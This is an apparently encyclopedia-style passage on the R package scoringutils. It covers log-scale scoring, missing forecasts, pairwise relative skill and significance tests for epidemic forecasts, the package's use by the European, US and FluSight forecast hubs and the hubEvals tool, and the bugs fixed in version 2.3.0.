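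The log error also measures how well a model predicted growth. If cases grow from y₀ at an average rate r for t weeks, they reach y₀ exp(rt), and a forecast based on the rate r̂ has a log error of t|r̂ − r|. Suppose 1,000 weekly cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per week for two weeks, to 1,492. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.4 predicts 2,226 and misses by 734 cases, while one who assumed no growth misses by 492. Both got the growth rate wrong by 0.2, so they have the same log error of 0.4.

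If the standard deviation of the outcomes is proportional to their mean, the expected score on the log scale is roughly the same for large and small targets. The ensemble's forecasts at the European hub nearly met this condition. Their WIS on the original scale grew roughly with the forecast median to the power 0.83–0.89, rather than the power of 1 that exact proportionality would give. Taking logs therefore slightly overcorrected, and small targets had somewhat higher scores.

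Bosse and colleagues compared the original and log scales on seven models' forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same for a single target but changed noticeably when scores were averaged over weeks and countries, although the hub ensemble stayed first. For cases, ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because its overshooting was penalised less. The baseline did worse because it often gave zero a substantial probability, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms. More generally, the original scale penalises missing a peak most, while the log scale gives more weight to missing the start of a rise from low numbers.

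The comparison left out about 13% of observations as anomalies and a few wildly wrong forecasts (under 0.2% for each model). The authors did this to isolate the effect of the logarithm, and they say a normal evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

The main drawback of taking logarithms is that small numbers can get too much weight. Zero has no logarithm, so the usual approach is to add 1 to every value first. Forecasting 2 deaths when there are none then gives the same error as forecasting 3,002 when there are 1,000. With an offset of 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest countries had the most influence. A larger offset reduces the weight on small numbers, but a very large one brings back the weighting of the original scale.

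Bracher and colleagues see the heavy weight of large outbreaks as an advantage, since those matter most for public health. Neither scale is right for every purpose, and the 2023 article recommends the log scale as an addition to the original one. The package can score both at once:

```r
no_negatives <- function(x) pmax(x, 0)

fc |>
  transform_forecasts(append = FALSE, fun = no_negatives) |>
  transform_forecasts(offset = 1, fun = log_shift) |>
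  score() |>
  summarise_scores(by = c("model", "target_type", "scale"))
```

The first call to `transform_forecasts()` replaces the few negative values in the example data with zero. The second adds a log version of every forecast and a `scale` column to tell the versions apart, so `by` must include `scale`.

The logarithm has to be taken before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the finished scores makes them improper. In a simulation in the 2023 article, the correct forecast had a spread of 1, but the log of the CRPS was best on average for a spread of 0.9, so scoring this way rewarded overconfidence.

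### Missing forecasts

In the example data, UMass-MechBayes has an average WIS of 52.7 and the ensemble has 8,993. UMass-MechBayes looks 170 times better only because it didn't forecast cases. `get_forecast_counts()` shows such gaps, so it should come before any comparison.

One solution is to keep only the targets that every model forecast, which is the default of `filter_scores()`. This leaves 119 death forecasts per model, and UMass-MechBayes now scores worse than the ensemble (49.6 versus 41.3). The comparison is fair for those targets, but the filter discards 411 of the 887 scores, including every case forecast. A model that doesn't forecast a target type can thus remove that type from the evaluation of all the other models.

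The alternative is to fill the gaps with `impute_missing_scores()`. Filling in UMass-MechBayes' 128 missing case scores gives these averages:

| Missing score replaced by | Average WIS of UMass-MechBayes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| worst score on that target | 15,390 | it would have done as badly as the worst model |
| baseline's score | 14,268 | it would have done as well as the baseline |
| mean score on that target | 11,236 | it would have been average |

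The baseline scores 14,321, so UMass-MechBayes ranks last of four with the first method and third with the others. These averages consist almost entirely of other models' errors on cases and provide almost no information about UMass-MechBayes. Imputation makes more sense for EpiNow2, which is missing only nine death forecasts. Its average is between 10,450 and 10,453 with every method.

The choice also affects whether teams submit. If the organisers fill gaps with the mean score, a team that expects to do worse than average in a difficult week gains by not submitting a forecast. Filling gaps with the worst score removes that incentive but heavily penalises a team for missing a deadline.

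With the worst-score method, only the imputed total is meaningful. The function takes the maximum of each column separately, so the three WIS components of UMass-MechBayes add up to 17,379 instead of 15,390. For coverage, the maximum means that the outcome fell inside the interval, which is not the worst result.

### Relative skill

Relative skill compares models two at a time, so each pair needs to share targets only with each other. For models i and j, let θᵢⱼ be the mean score of i divided by the mean score of j on the targets that both forecast. With M models, the relative skill of model i is the geometric mean of its ratios, including the ratio of 1 with itself:

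θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢₘ)^(1/M)

For scores where lower is better, a value below 1 means the model performed better than average. The geometric mean treats ratios symmetrically. If a model has twice the error of one rival and half the error of another, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the ordinary mean of these two ratios would be 1.25.

For deaths two weeks ahead, Bosse and colleagues report these ratios, from which the last two columns follow:

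| Model | vs baseline | vs EpiNow2 | vs UMass | vs ensemble | Relative skill | Scaled to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| EpiNow2 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Baseline | 1 | 2.34 | 3.12 | 4.00 | 2.32 | 1 |

The ensemble's ratios multiply to 0.115, and the fourth root of that is 0.58. Dividing 0.58 by the baseline's 2.32 gives a scaled relative skill of 0.25, which means the ensemble's error is about a quarter of the baseline's.

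This is the same as the direct ratio between the two models. If all models forecast the same targets, each model's relative skill is its mean score divided by the geometric mean of all the models' mean scores, and the scaling cancels that common divisor. The method therefore makes a difference only when forecasts are missing, and here EpiNow2 is missing only a few.

The following code produces the ratios and both skill columns:

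```r
score(fc[horizon == 2]) |>
  get_pairwise_comparisons(by = "target_type",
                           baseline = "EuroCOVIDhub-baseline")
```

This step needs the individual scores. Averaging first can change which targets two models appear to share.

Relative skill adjusts for some targets being harder than others, but not for a model being unusually good at the targets its team chose. If a team forecasts only quiet weeks and its method works best in quiet weeks, its ratios will be too favourable. The unscaled value also depends on which other models are included, since adding a very poor model improves the relative skill of all the others. Bosse and colleagues suggested in 2022 comparing only models that provide at least half of the forecasts, to avoid pairs with no targets in common.

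### Significance tests

`get_pairwise_comparisons()` also returns a p-value for each pair of models. By default it uses a rank-based Wilcoxon test. Both versions of the paper describe this as the rank-sum test, which is for two independent groups. But the manual by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2026), *Package 'scoringutils'*, specifies the signed-rank test, which compares the two models' scores target by target. The signed-rank test is the better choice because both models forecast the same targets, some of which are harder than others. The other option, a permutation test, uses the difference in mean scores, so it matches the score ratios more closely.

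Both tests assume that the targets are independent, which makes the p-values too small. The ensemble and UMass-MechBayes each made 44 death forecasts two weeks ahead, for four countries in eleven weeks. Suppose the difference between the two models each week is the same in all four countries, because the same wave hits them together. The data then contain only eleven separate comparisons, but the test treats them as 44 and so underestimates the standard error by half. A difference of 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.13, would look like one of 3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.003. The function also reports adjusted p-values, which correct for testing many pairs of models but not for dependence between targets.

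Real countries are less closely linked, so the error is usually smaller. Bosse and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over the correlated group, here the four countries in each week, before running the test. This works only if no forecasts are missing within the group. Averaging also doesn't remove the correlation between neighbouring weeks, so the p-value may still be too small.

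## Use by forecast hubs, reception and limits

Bosse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the US, German-Polish and European COVID-19 hubs all used scoringutils for their evaluations. The evidence is strongest for the European hub, whose main evaluation names the package in its methods. A paper that reports the WIS did not necessarily use scoringutils, because several packages can compute it.

### The European COVID-19 hub

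In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023), Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues evaluated the hub's forecasts for 32 countries from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022. The hub received forecasts from 48 models and combined them each week into an ensemble. It used the mean of the models' values at each quantile level until 26 July 2021, when it switched to the median. The evaluation compares 29 of the models with the ensemble.

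The study used scoringutils to score the forecasts, after excluding those for any week whose reported count later changed by more than 5%, and for the week after it. Because many models skipped some countries or weeks, the study ranked them by relative skill on the weighted interval score (WIS), scaled to a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count with growing uncertainty.

The ensemble's median score was 0.71, where 1 is as good as the baseline. The median for the individual models was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble beat 83% of the other models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths, where each score covers one model in one country at one horizon.

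For cases, the ensemble's median score worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, and its intervals became too narrow. For deaths, the score worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76.

The evaluation also supported the switch from mean to median. When rebuilt for the whole year, the unweighted mean ensemble scored 1.81 relative to the baseline for deaths one week ahead, and the unweighted median ensemble scored 0.61. A single extreme forecast can pull the mean a long way but barely moves the median.

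Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the package in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* to study how many models such an ensemble needs. They formed ensembles from many combinations of the hub's models in five countries. Most of the improvement came with the first three or four models, and picking the models that had recently performed best brought no consistent gain. They advise hub organisers to collect around four to six models and take the plain median of their forecasts.

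### The German-Polish and US COVID-19 hubs

There is less direct evidence that the German-Polish hub used scoringutils. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) used the package to score forecasts submitted to the hub over 21 weeks. For cases two weeks ahead, the combined forecasts of a small group of researchers and volunteers had a WIS 11% lower than that of an ensemble of the hub's other models. However, this study was by scoringutils developers and was not the hub's own evaluation. The hub's evaluation of early 2021, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), used proper scoring rules and interval coverage, but that alone doesn't establish which software calculated the results.

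The US hub built scoringutils into its tools. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer et al., 2022) presents covidHubUtils, an R package for loading, plotting and scoring the hub's forecasts. Some of its functions need version 1.2.2 of scoringutils, according to its installation guide, *Utility functions for the COVID-19 forecast hub*. The example on the help page for its scoring function, *score_forecasts*, begins by loading scoringutils. The function returns the absolute error, the WIS with its three components, and coverage. Individual evaluations of the US forecasts may have used other code.

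### Influenza forecasts and the disease control centres

Bosse and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) use the package. Several publications confirm that the CDC does.

Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, used version 1.2.2 to score forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions in the US states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. They included models that had submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts. The FluSight ensemble did as follows:

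| Season | Ensemble's average WIS | Baseline's average WIS | Ensemble's relative WIS | Ensemble's rank by average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 13.86 | 16.99 | 0.82 | 2nd of 23 |
| 2022–23 | 51.72 | 67.69 | 0.77 | 5th of 18 |

The ensemble's WIS nearly quadrupled in the second season, but so did the baseline's, and the ensemble improved slightly relative to the baseline. It was still badly overconfident when admissions changed quickly. In the worst week of 2022–23, its four-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 15% of the outcomes. Within each season, the top five models were the same on the log scale as on the natural scale.

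Two of the 18 models in 2022–23 were labelled as AI or machine learning. One, an ensemble that also includes statistical models, ranked fourth by relative WIS, and the other ranked twelfth.

The CDC has also used the scores to build forecasts. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored each team's influenza forecasts with scoringutils and gave more weight to models with a better relative WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks. No weighting method was consistently best. For national forecasts, a weighted mean based on the previous two weeks had a WIS 20% lower than the plain median's in 2024–25, but 2.3 times the median's in 2022–23. The researchers conclude that the plain median may remain the better choice for now.

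CDC's R package, forecasttools, prepares FluSight submissions for scoringutils. The example in CDC's *scoring flu forecasts* covers 39 models. In its table of national forecasts, the model UGA_flucast-OKeeffe has an average WIS of 430 and the ensemble has one of 1,200. The two averages may cover different weeks, so they don't show which model performed better.

The ECDC's link to scoringutils is weaker. The ECDC funded the European hub, some of its staff co-wrote the evaluation by Sherratt and colleagues, and its weekly reports on disease threats cited the hub's forecasts. It therefore used forecasts from a hub evaluated with scoringutils, but this doesn't show that its staff run the package themselves.

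### How hubEvals connects hubs to the package

The hubEvals package, part of the shared software hubverse, converts submissions into scoringutils forecast objects and scores them. Hubs that use hubverse therefore don't have to write their own conversion code.

The `output_type` column marks each row of a submission as, for example, a quantile, mean, median or sample. The user passes the submissions and observed values to `score_model_out()`, which applies the conversion for that type. hubverse's *Changelog* lists separate conversion functions for quantiles, point forecasts and category probabilities. Because the column distinguishes means from medians, the evaluator knows which error to use for a point forecast.

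Version 0.1.0 of hubEvals added scoring on the log and other scales, and version 0.2.0 added support for sample forecasts, including joint ones. For joint forecasts, the argument `compound_taskid_set` lists the columns that stay fixed within one draw. If each draw is a path over four weeks for one country, forecast date and country stay fixed and the horizon varies. In scoringutils, `joint_across` instead lists the columns that vary, here the horizon. According to hubverse's *Package {hubEvals}*, the scores are correct only if the user supplies the set of columns given in the hub's configuration file.

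Newer hubs for influenza and other respiratory diseases can therefore use scoringutils with little extra work. But a hub that collects forecasts with hubverse doesn't necessarily use scoringutils, because it can score them with other software.

### Adoption and reception

At the end of November 2024, R-universe listed six packages that depended on scoringutils, 300 scripts that used it, about 1,300 downloads in the previous month and 49 GitHub stars. Download counts include automated installations, so the number of people using it was probably smaller. These figures are modest, but one script at a hub can score forecasts from dozens of teams.

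The paper describing the package still appears to be a preprint. Becker and colleagues, who include Bosse and Funk, cited it as one in November 2026.

The studies above cite scoringutils as software and don't assess its quality. Bosse, an author of the package, also co-wrote the main European evaluation, the study of ensemble size and the FluSight evaluation. The work by Frutos and colleagues is better evidence of outside confidence because none of them wrote the package. The hubs' decision to build their own tools on scoringutils also suggests that they trust it, since replacing it later would take work.

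### The limits named in 2024

The most detailed criticism of scoringutils comes from its developers. In the 2024 paper, Bosse and colleagues described the lack of statistical testing, beyond p-values for pairs of models, as an important limitation.

Later releases have changed little here. Version 2.3.0 stopped `add_relative_skill()` from running a test by default, but only because the function never returned the p-values. The package still has no Diebold-Mariano test, which compares two forecasters' average scores while allowing for correlation between successive errors. Sherratt and colleagues mention this test but used no formal test because it was unclear how best to compare many models at once, a problem that adding the test to scoringutils would not solve.

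The second limitation was the small number of forecast types. The authors have since added most of what they planned, and the package now accepts ordered categories and joint forecasts of several quantities. The paper also mentioned forecasts given as probabilities for ranges, such as 0–99 or 100–499 admissions. Users can now enter these as ordered categories, but the ranked probability score treats every step between neighbouring ranges as equal, however wide the ranges are. Distributions given as formulas still have no forecast type, so scoringRules remains the more direct choice for them.

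Its developers also acknowledged that scoringutils overlaps with other packages, especially yardstick. They wanted it to become a bridge between packages and planned functions to convert data to and from yardstick's format. Releases up to 2.3.0 convert between scoringutils' own types, but not to or from yardstick's format. The overlap has grown because yardstick now has its own WIS.

Finally, the paper said that the package lacked many plots available elsewhere, particularly for checking calibration. Version 2.3.0 added `plot_discrimination()`, which plots the probabilities from yes/no forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. For a good forecaster, the two groups lie far apart, but the plot doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

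### Calculation errors fixed in 2026

Besides the input problems described earlier, version 2.3.0 corrected several errors in the calculations themselves:

| Function | Error before version 2.3.0 | Who could have been affected |
|---|---|---|
| `bias_quantile()` | wrong bias if the quantile levels were not in order | users who called the function directly |
| `ae_median_sample()`, `se_mean_sample()` | wrong error for a single outcome with a plain vector of draws | users who called the functions directly |
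| `rps_ordinal()`, `logs_categorical()` | wrong scores if the category labels were not in the order of the factor levels | users who called the functions directly |
| `get_pairwise_comparisons()`, `add_relative_skill()` | included conflicting scores for the same forecast without a warning | users whose score table contained such conflicts |
| `wis()` | returned NaN (not a number) for forecasts with 0% and 100% quantiles | users whose forecasts had both levels |

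The problems in the first three rows should not affect anyone who used only `score()`, which puts quantile levels and categories in order and passes draws as a matrix. The bias error can't have changed the main results of the European and FluSight evaluations, because those results are based on the WIS and coverage.

The bug in pairwise comparisons is more serious for hubs, since many rank their models by relative skill. It could occur if someone removed a column such as `target_type` after scoring. The function now stops with an error message instead. Earlier comparisons based on edited score tables may be wrong and are worth rerunning.

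The error in `wis()` was easier to notice. For a 100% interval, α is 0, so the penalty factor 2/α is infinite. If the outcome fell inside the interval, the function multiplied this factor by zero, which gives NaN in R. Any average that included the score also became NaN. The hubs' standard quantiles run from 1% to 99%, so their forecasts did not trigger the error.
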